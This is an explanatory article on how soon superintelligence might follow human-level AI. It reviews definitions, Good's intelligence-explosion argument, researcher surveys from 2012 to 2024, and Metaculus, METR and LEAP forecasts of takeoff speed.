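# How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI: what experts say and how far to believe them

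## What the question means: human-level AI, superintelligence and the time between them

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do people's work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Experts who expect to see both disagree about the interval, which is the time between them. Some think superintelligence would follow within days or months, others allow a few years, and others expect decades or doubt that there would be any distinct jump. Many writers call the transition from one to the other the takeoff.

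When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from how soon superintelligence would follow it, though people often confuse the two. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that someone could think human-level AI is a very long way off, or have no opinion on the date, and still expect superintelligence to follow quickly. A forecast that gives only a date for superintelligence doesn't show how long a gap the forecaster expects. Someone who says 2060 may expect human-level AI in 2058 and superintelligence two years later, or human-level AI in 2030 and then thirty years of hard work.

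### Human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers mostly use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but they define it differently. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a new term because existing ones would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They also wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, because "human-level intelligence" is an elusive notion that puts some experts off. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

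This is still fairly vague, as they admitted. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. "Most professions" could also mean either most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most working people have. A machine that could drive, serve in shops and do office work might come close to meeting the second definition but fail at most occupations on any list.

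Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In their 2023 survey, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Because the definition includes price, a machine that operates better than any surgeon but costs more than the surgeon does not meet it.

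The core of that wording comes from a 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey, notes that its definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so surveys using the weaker definition should, other things equal, produce earlier dates. A more demanding definition of human-level AI also shortens the interval before superintelligence, provided the definition of superintelligence stays the same, because the interval starts later.

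Two more definitions come up often. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same milestone as Grace's HLMI, but with occupations in place of tasks, yet researchers have predicted that it would come decades later. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of the public, uses a less demanding definition, in which machines do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today, each better than today's median human. The definition specifies today's tasks because the work people do changes, and the milestone could otherwise keep moving further away.

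### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". For their questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom wrote a more concrete end point, machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This compares the machine with every human rather than the typical human, so it must beat the best surgeon and the best lawyer by a wide margin, though it need not do so in every profession.

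The later surveys use a different end point. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), from the Berkeley research group where Grace works, asked about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", defined in brackets as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. So if the first HLMI cost a little less than a human worker, and cheaper hardware cut its cost to a thousandth over the next few years, it would meet the condition without becoming any more capable.

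It is not obvious whether such a machine would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because he allowed for three forms of superintelligence. One is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Another is a very large number of minds that work together well enough to outdo any existing group of people. The third is a mind as far above the human mind in quality as the human mind is above a chimpanzee's or a dolphin's. Enough cheap copies of a human-level machine might amount to the collective form. If so, reaching that form could mostly require buying more computers, whereas the qualitative form might require new ideas. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually develop the others, but how long that would take is in dispute.

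None of these sources puts a number on "greatly" or "vastly", but Bostrom did define stages. His takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has access to today's information and tools. Later the machine passes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and the takeoff is complete only when it reaches what he called strong superintelligence, vastly above even that. The surveys used lower thresholds, so their estimates measure something different from the time to strong superintelligence, which one would expect to be longer.

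### Slow, moderate and fast

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff of three weeks doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Duration mattered to him because it affects what people could do in response. In a slow takeoff they could train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one they would have to rely on the institutions and security systems they already had. In a fast one they would have almost no time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on preparations made beforehand.

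Terms such as "fast" and "moderate" can still mislead. Müller and Bostrom took their respondents' answers about the first two years after HLMI as evidence that experts give a low probability to a "fast takeoff", but Bostrom's own book classes a two-year takeoff as moderate. It is therefore safer to give the length of time.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea behind the shorter estimates is older than any of these surveys. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which contains the better-known version of the argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any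 man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next.

Good's machine is already superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, so the 1965 argument strictly concerns what happens after the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. It applies to the interval itself only if the process can begin with a machine that is merely as good as people at designing machines, or perhaps somewhat worse but cheap and numerous. The looser 1959 version allows for this. The extension is plausible, but much of the disagreement about the interval is over whether it holds.

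The argument also doesn't imply any particular speed. If the first round of improvement took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, which never exceeds two years however many rounds there are. If each round were only a tenth shorter than the one before, the total would approach ten years. Both are intelligence explosions, since every gain speeds up the next. If each round took longer than the last because the easy improvements were gone, there would be no explosion, even though machines would still be improving machines.

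AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that a feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. This claim is about technology in general, and the survey rightly asked about it separately from machines vastly better than humans, since either could happen without the other. Machines no smarter than people might speed up technology a great deal if there were enough of them, while a superintelligence might have to wait for factories to be built and experiments to be run.

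Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but we can learn little about the interval from his mistake, because the machine that was supposed to start the explosion was not built.

### What "given HLMI" means

Both survey teams avoided the confusion between date and interval by asking for a conditional probability. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to estimate how likely superintelligence is to follow within two years and within thirty.

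This allows a sceptic to give a high answer without inconsistency. Take someone who puts the chance that HLMI will ever exist at 20%, but thinks that, if it does, superintelligence is as likely as not to follow within two years. The conditional probability is 50%. The probability that both things happen is the product:

P(HLMI, then superintelligence within two years) = P(HLMI) × P(superintelligence within two years, given HLMI) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

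So 50% and 10% are both correct reports of this person's opinion, but a reader who mistakes the 50% for an unconditional forecast will overestimate the probability by a factor of five.

The length of the interval may also depend on when HLMI arrives. A respondent might think that an early HLMI would improve slowly because there would be too little computing hardware, and that a late one would improve quickly because enough hardware would already exist. To give a single answer, the respondent has to average over possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each is. Two people with the same theory of takeoff could then give different conditional probabilities just because they expect HLMI in different decades.

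### One course of progress, several intervals

An example shows how much the definitions matter. This table gives invented dates for a single course of progress, on which everyone concerned agrees.

| Invented date | What machines can do | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| January 2040 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it |
| January 2044 | Most professions, far better than any person | Müller and Bostrom's end point |
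| March 2050 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it |
| December 2050 | Every profession, vastly better or vastly more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' end point |

The long delay after 2044 is due to a few hard-to-automate manual tasks, say, wiring old houses. Once engineers build a robot that does these slightly better and slightly more cheaply than an electrician, the remaining step is short, because machines are already far ahead at everything else and mass production makes the robot very cheap by the end of the year.

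The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is nine months under the later surveys' definitions and four years under Müller and Bostrom's. It is almost eleven years if measured from Müller and Bostrom's HLMI to AI Impacts' end point. It is negative if measured from HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it to Müller and Bostrom's end point, which comes six years earlier. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every line of the table, and newspapers could still report that one believes in sudden takeoff and the other in gradual change.

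The example depends on the machines being good at some things long before others. If all their abilities rose together, the two versions of HLMI would arrive much closer together, and the choice between them would matter less. Müller and Bostrom remarked that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared as more or less along a single dimension. A machine that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at physical work, for example, has no single moment at which it becomes human-level. The date depends on its weakest ability if the definition requires "every task", and on something nearer the middle of its range if the definition requires "most professions". Under the stricter definition, such a machine could outdo every living mathematician for a decade before the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence even began.

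Researchers also have no settled view of which abilities AI will gain last. In a survey by Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to wire a new home within 17 years and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22. That forecast is now three years old, and the mathematics could well come first.

The order in which jobs are automated matters for more than the date, since an intelligence explosion requires only machines that can do AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. If that is right, AI research will be automated late, and the feedback loop will start at about the time HLMI arrives. If AI research is automated early, the loop could run for years before machines can do jobs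 such as wiring a house, and the interval between HLMI and superintelligence might then be very short even though the whole process had been slow.

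## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In four surveys, AI researchers estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom ran the first in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts ran the others in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all four, the median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. The median chance within thirty years ranged from 50% to 75%. Other polls in the same period covered only when each milestone would arrive, so they are much less informative about the gap between them.

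### The respondents and the questions

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups with quite different outlooks. Of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 43 replied. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about easy progress. Of 111 people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), 72 replied. Most of these did technical work, and they thought the field should return to the goal of general AI. Of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, 26 replied. Of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, 29 replied.

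That makes 170 replies from 549 people, or 31%. The number of separate people may be slightly lower, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups twice. About two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, who knew who was asking because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and someone who found the subject silly might well not have replied.

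Respondents estimated the probability that superintelligence would follow within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years, assuming HLMI was achieved. They chose each answer from a menu in one-percentage-point steps.

AI Impacts tried to reach ordinary machine learning researchers, whether or not they were interested in superintelligence. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators wrote to researchers who had recently published at either of two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 people, or 21%, responded. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same conferences, and 738, or 17%, replied.

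AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was much larger. The team found 18,459 working addresses for authors who had published at six venues, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each respondent could claim $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitations only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions would not influence whether they took part.

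All three AI Impacts surveys worded the interval question identically and used the same two horizons as Müller and Bostrom. But they defined both ends of the interval differently. It starts at the stricter definition of HLMI and ends when machines are vastly better or vastly cheaper than people at all professions.

Grace and colleagues believed their 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to that time. To keep it short, however, AI Impacts gave each participant only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and it counts just 282 answers to the one about superintelligence. That is still enough to place the median fairly well, since sampling error alone leaves the true median between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the answers received.

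Differences between the people who responded and those who did not are harder to allow for. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of the two groups in 2023. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. People at AI companies can best see how much AI research AI can already do, so their underrepresentation could matter more for estimates of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence than for most topics. The direction of the effect is unclear, since they may know more about both the obstacles and the speed of progress. The survey does not seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts, as only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive.

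### The chance of superintelligence within two and thirty years

The table gives median answers, except for the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys, which come from a curve that averages respondents' individual forecasts. The columns on faster technology come from a separate question, which Müller and Bostrom did not ask.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Tenfold faster technology within 2 years | Tenfold faster technology within 30 years |
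|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 2040 | 10% | 75% | not asked | not asked |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 2048 | 10% | 60% | not asked | not asked |
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 15% | 90% | not asked | not asked |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 5% | 55% | not asked | not asked |
| Most-cited authors | 2050 | 5% | 50% | not asked | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
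| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 75% is well above the median in three of their four groups because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at AGI conferences, whose median was 90%. These people had chosen to work on general AI, or at least to attend a conference about it, so their high estimate is unsurprising. It is more surprising that the philosophers and theorists, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as often critical of the field's claims, gave a slightly higher figure than either the Greek researchers or the most-cited authors.

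The most-cited authors are probably the best guide to what mainstream technical researchers thought in 2013, though the survey included only 29 of them. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years was 50%, the same as that of the conference authors surveyed in 2016. The apparent fall from 75% to 50% between the two surveys therefore probably reflects who answered rather than a change in researchers' views.

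The change of wording should have led similar people to give higher probabilities in 2016 than in 2013. The stricter definition of HLMI should shorten the interval, and counting machines that are vastly cheaper makes superintelligence easier to reach. Requiring "all professions" instead of "most" adds little, because a machine that can already do every task better than people has largely met that requirement. The probability for two years was higher in 2016, at 10% against 5%, but the probability for thirty years was not, perhaps because many respondents didn't weigh the definitions that closely.

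Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect systems to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years" after HLMI. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", this fairly describes the sample as a whole, but not the most-cited authors, who gave even odds. The sentence is also easy to misread as an estimate of the gap's length. The thirty-year horizon came from the questionnaire, and a respondent who expected a gap of three years and one who expected a gap of twenty-eight would both have given a high probability for it.

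Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed widely about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Their mean probability that it would follow within two years was 19%, almost twice the median, so a minority must have given quite high probabilities. For thirty years, the mean was 62%, well below the median of 75%, so a minority must have given very low ones. The standard deviation of the thirty-year answers was 35 percentage points. With a mean of 62%, the largest possible is about 49 points, which would require everyone to answer either 0% or 100%. Someone who wanted to give every respondent equal weight would use the mean, and so would put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at about one in five.

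None of the surveys asked about any point between two years and thirty, so an estimate of the typical interval needs some assumption about what happens in between. Suppose that from the second year on, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. For Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, the probability that it has not yet arrived falls from 0.90 in year 2 to 0.25 in year 30, which takes a yearly chance of about 4.5%. It reaches one half when

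0.90 × 0.955ⁿ = 0.50

which gives n ≈ 13, or about 15 years after HLMI. The same calculation gives 9 years for the AGI conferences and 22 years for the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. For the most-cited authors and for the 2016 survey no calculation is necessary, since their medians reach 50% at exactly thirty years.

If the probability instead rises by the same number of points each year, the time until it reaches 50% increases from 15 years to 19 for Müller and Bostrom's sample, from 9 to 15 for the AGI conferences, and from 22 to 24 for the later AI Impacts surveys. The median answers for two years and for thirty may also come from different people, so the curve between them may not match anyone's view. Still, medians of 10% at two years and 60% at thirty are hard to reconcile with a typical expectation of either three years or a hundred. Among the researchers who answered, the middle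 estimate was a gap of roughly two decades, with a great deal of probability on either side.

### Faster technology and the argument for an explosion

AI Impacts asked other participants how likely it was, assuming HLMI existed, that machine intelligence would make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide, for instance ten times as fast. The median answers in all three surveys were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

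So at both horizons, respondents thought a tenfold speed-up in technological progress was more likely than machines vastly better than humans. That makes sense at two years, since enough machines of roughly human ability could speed up research even without superintelligence. Someone who thinks this is likely would expect dramatic change soon after HLMI but a longer wait for superintelligence.

The difference at thirty years, between a median of 80% for the speed-up and 60% for superintelligence, is harder to explain. A decade at ten times the old pace would contain a century of progress at the old pace, which would probably include large reductions in the cost of computing. Machines that could already do every task would then become vastly cheaper to run, and that alone would count as superintelligence under the AI Impacts wording. Perhaps respondents overlooked the words "vastly cheaper"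 and thought only about ability, or perhaps they expected the speed-up to come near the end of the thirty years. In 2023, different people answered the two questions (298 for one and 282 for the other), so no individual had to reconcile the two answers.

The remaining question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" and offered five answers. The figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023 all come from AI Impacts, and 299 people answered the question in 2023.

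| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The answers are spread almost evenly over the scale, except that few people chose the highest answer. In each survey the median respondent said "about even chance". In 2016, 49% chose one of the two lower answers, so a shift of one or two percentage points would have made the median "unlikely". If we treat each answer as the middle of its range, the average probability is 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

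Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence. This seems right, and it is worth keeping the second half in view. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong by a clear margin, against 47% who leaned the other way. Few researchers would find a split like that on, say, whether a bridge will stand up at all reassuring, and it is hardly a basis for dismissing the argument or for relying on it. (Anyone who checks the journal paper should know that one of its charts labels the answers the wrong way round, with "quite likely" beside 0–20%. The questionnaire and the published percentages have them in the right order.)

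This question doesn't directly measure the gap between HLMI and superintelligence, because AI could be doing nearly all research well before HLMI, and faster technological progress is not the same as superior machines. A respondent could rate the argument quite likely to be correct and still expect a long gap, or think the argument poor and expect a short one.

### Polls that asked only for dates

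Müller and Bostrom summarise two small polls that came before theirs. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to participants at an AGI conference, and 21 people answered. The respondents gave even odds that a machine could pass a school examination for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass a Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045.

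If passing a Turing test means roughly the ability of an ordinary adult, the participants expected machines to take about five years to get from there to the ability of the best scientists. Superintelligence as Müller and Bostrom defined it would presumably take longer, because it has to surpass even the best humans by a wide margin in most professions. The participants were enthusiasts for general AI, and even they did not expect machines to pass through the range of human ability in a few weeks. But five years is the difference between two median dates, not the median of the differences that individuals expected, and with 21 respondents neither figure would be very reliable.

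In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran an anonymous paper survey of participants at another conference and received 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, but that gives only the start of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom remark that this group was a bit more guarded than the one in 2009, though many of the same people were in both.

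In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent a larger survey to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 took part. It was a follow-up to the 2016 survey, but AI Impacts warns that much of its data is not directly comparable with the surveys before and after it, because Zhang's team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for even odds of HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042, while the date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The 2098 date is hard to reconcile with the earlier answers on the interval,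 since a machine vastly better than people at all professions could do every occupation. Portfolio does not report whether the fourth round repeated the question about superintelligence. The survey team thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

The most recent poll is a small one by the online publication Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives some of the results. Cybernews asked separately about AGI, which it defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which it defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide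 range of intellectual fields. 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already exists, while only 5.9% thought superintelligence does.

Cybernews asked for the two dates separately, but its figures imply that at least 16% of respondents believe AGI is here and superintelligence is not. For them the interval has already begun, so unless they think AGI appeared within the last few days, they have ruled out the shortest proposed gap, which is a few days. Of the whole sample, 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than twenty-five. The percentages don't show which respondents chose which pair of dates, so one cannot subtract one set of dates from the other to find the interval that any of them expected. The poll is also small, and its definition of AGI is much weaker than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and sets no condition on cost.

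### What changed over a decade

Researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed a good deal. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved by only a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues then found that this date moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. By December 2024 it had moved another five years earlier.

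Their answers about the interval hardly changed. The two-year median stayed at 10% in every survey. The thirty-year median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, then stayed there through the year when the HLMI date moved most. That rise is probably weak evidence of a change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median often stays the same and then jumps by ten points when a few answers change. AI Impacts also gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so fewer than the 352 people who replied in 2016 would have seen this one. The distribution of answers on the explosion argument changed a little more, but with 299 answers, chance alone can shift a 20% share by nearly five points in either direction.

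One possible explanation for this stability is that researchers already had a settled view of how intelligence builds on itself, and learned little from ChatGPT about what would happen after human-level AI. That would be reasonable, since a machine that writes good prose is evidence that HLMI is nearer, but not evidence of how fast HLMI would improve.

Alternatively, the respondents may have had no settled view. Many people say ten per cent when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out, and someone who has never considered the question can give that answer in a few seconds. Few respondents had thought a great deal even about when HLMI would arrive, so probably few had worked out what would follow it. The published medians fit both explanations. Asking the same people again, or asking for their reasons, would help distinguish the two.

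The three AI Impacts surveys used the same wording and sampled much the same population, so their agreement shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't independently confirm that the estimate is right. Their latest answers on the interval date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and researchers had seen far less of what AI could contribute to AI research than they have now.

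## What forecasting panels and interviews add

Forecasting platforms, panels and interviews with AI company staff offer newer evidence than the surveys of 2012 to 2023, but most of them measure something related to the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence rather than the gap itself. The exception is Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, where the median forecast in 2026 was that superintelligence would arrive about 28 months after a weak form of AGI. The surveys imply a gap of about two decades, but they define both human-level AI and superintelligence differently.

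### Metaculus: a direct forecast of the gap

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the user casens (2021) posted *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which asked for the number of months between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. By 2026, 357 people had given forecasts, and their combined forecast had a median of 28.1 months. It gave a 25% chance that the gap would be shorter than 8.45 months and a 25% chance that it would be longer than 117 months, or nearly ten years.

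The site also shows how much probability lies at the extremes. This table breaks down the combined Metaculus forecast from July 2025, when 320 people had taken part and the median was 29.9 months.

| Time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than about a day | 1.2% |
| A day to 8 months | 23.8% |
| 8 months to 2½ years | 25% |
| 2½ to 10 years | 25% |
| 10 to 50 years | 12.9% |
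| More than 50 years | 12.1% |

Half of the forecast probability is on superintelligence arriving between eight months and ten years after human-level AI. A gap of less than a day gets a probability just above zero, and a gap of more than fifty years gets ten times that.

Metaculus's definition of a first AGI is easier to meet than full human-level ability, as Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) points out. A single system must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 in the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college admission test), do well on a set of language comprehension problems, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, all without excessive training data. A machine could do all of this and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

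Metaculus calls an AI superintelligent if it can do every task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can learn or invent a way to do so within seven days. Physical tasks count, though the AI may design robots to do them. This definition covers a very wide range of tasks, but the AI need only match the best person at each, such as the best surgeon at surgery. The surveys' definitions required machines "vastly better" than people or greatly superior to them.

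Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the interval lasts two years or less at a little under 50%, against 10% in the surveys. Their interval starts earlier, from a weaker machine, which should make it longer, so the starting point can't explain the difference. It probably also ends earlier, at a lower bar, which may explain some of it. The rest presumably comes from who answers, since people on Metaculus choose which questions to forecast. They also have little prospect of finding out how well they did, because the site has scheduled the question to resolve in 2200.

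The forecast has changed over time, unlike the surveys' two-year median. In November 2024 the median on casens's question was 42.2 months, from 283 forecasters. By 2026 it had dropped by about a third, with most of the fall before July 2025. Another 74 people had joined by then, so it isn't clear how much anyone changed their mind. An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), ends the interval at a "superintelligent oracle", usually meaning an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. Its median rose slightly, from 19.1 months in February 2025 to 22.4 months that October, by which time 240 people had answered.

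These numbers do not fit well with the site's other forecasts. The same 2026 list on Metaculus has a median date of September 2027 for the first weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general AI, which must pass harder tests. Those dates are 38 months apart, but the forecast gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is only 28 months, which would put superintelligence ten months before general AI. That order makes no sense as a single person's forecast, because an AI that could match the best people at everything would easily pass the general AI tests. It can arise because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and because only 357 people forecast the gap, compared with about 1,900 who forecast the date of general AI.

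Metaculus also has questions about the world five years after AGI. If the gap is 28 months, superintelligence will have existed for over two and a half years by then. But the median forecast for world economic growth at that point is 7.4% a year, which individual countries have achieved without AI, and forecasters put the chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind to a computer at 4.5%. They may expect superintelligence to arrive later, or to change the economy slowly. Only 35 people answered the growth question, so their answers are weak evidence of what other forecasters expect.

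### Whether AI progress will triple in speed

The nonprofit METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot study on how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The speed of progress bears on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, but the study did not forecast that interval directly. Eight of the 18 participants had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The other ten were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts.

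METR defined "three times as fast" by growth in effective compute. This growth is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model if they had kept the older model's methods. If the newer model uses twice the computing power, and its methods require half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The event was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

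Tripling the pace of such growth is more drastic than it sounds, because the growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024 (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold over the six years. To grow a millionfold in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

The experts' median probability for this event was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and that the most likely source of acceleration was better post-training, the improvements developers make to a model after its initial training.

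These percentages partly reflect the deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027, so a speed-up that began in mid-2027 would have to more than triple the pace to meet the deadline. Someone who was sure that automated research would triple the pace, but expected the automation in 2032, should have answered close to zero.

METR's conditional questions partly avoid this problem. When METR asked participants to suppose that AI systems had surpassed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. If the experts had thought this achievement both uncertain and important, their probability should have risen. Maybe they already took it for granted, or thought that month-long projects leave out what matters most. But with only eight people, the median could also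 stay nearly the same because those near the middle didn't change their answers much. Neither group expected to learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many participants already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

The condition closest to human-level AI was that a panel of experts would agree that AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the study's experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical. This is probably the study's most useful result on the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, since it concerns what happens after AI matches people at the one job an intelligence explosion requires.

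Even so, a tripling in the pace of progress is far too small to produce a takeoff of days. If superintelligence lay fifteen years beyond human-level AI at the pace of 2018 to 2024, tripling that pace would shorten the gap to five years. To shorten it to a month, progress would have to be 180 times as fast. Someone could be certain that METR's event will happen and still expect a gap of several years, unless they also thought the tripling was only the first step in a continuing acceleration.

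The two groups disagreed much more about what a speed-up would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates but still disagreed. According to their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, but doubted that AGI would transform energy use anyway, because of physical obstacles and human intervention. So to some extent the two groups were picturing different scenarios.

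The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022, on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. This is only a weak reason to give them equal weight, because the tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and accuracy on three-year questions is a poor guide to accuracy on events that have never happened. METR calls its own results suggestive and its sample of experts unrepresentative, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

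### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute that worked with METR on the pilot also runs a much larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters answer new questions every month or so. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. This is mostly evidence about dates, not about how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI.

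The panel's best-known result is its forecast of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. On average, the experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society, and the rest to a moderate one.

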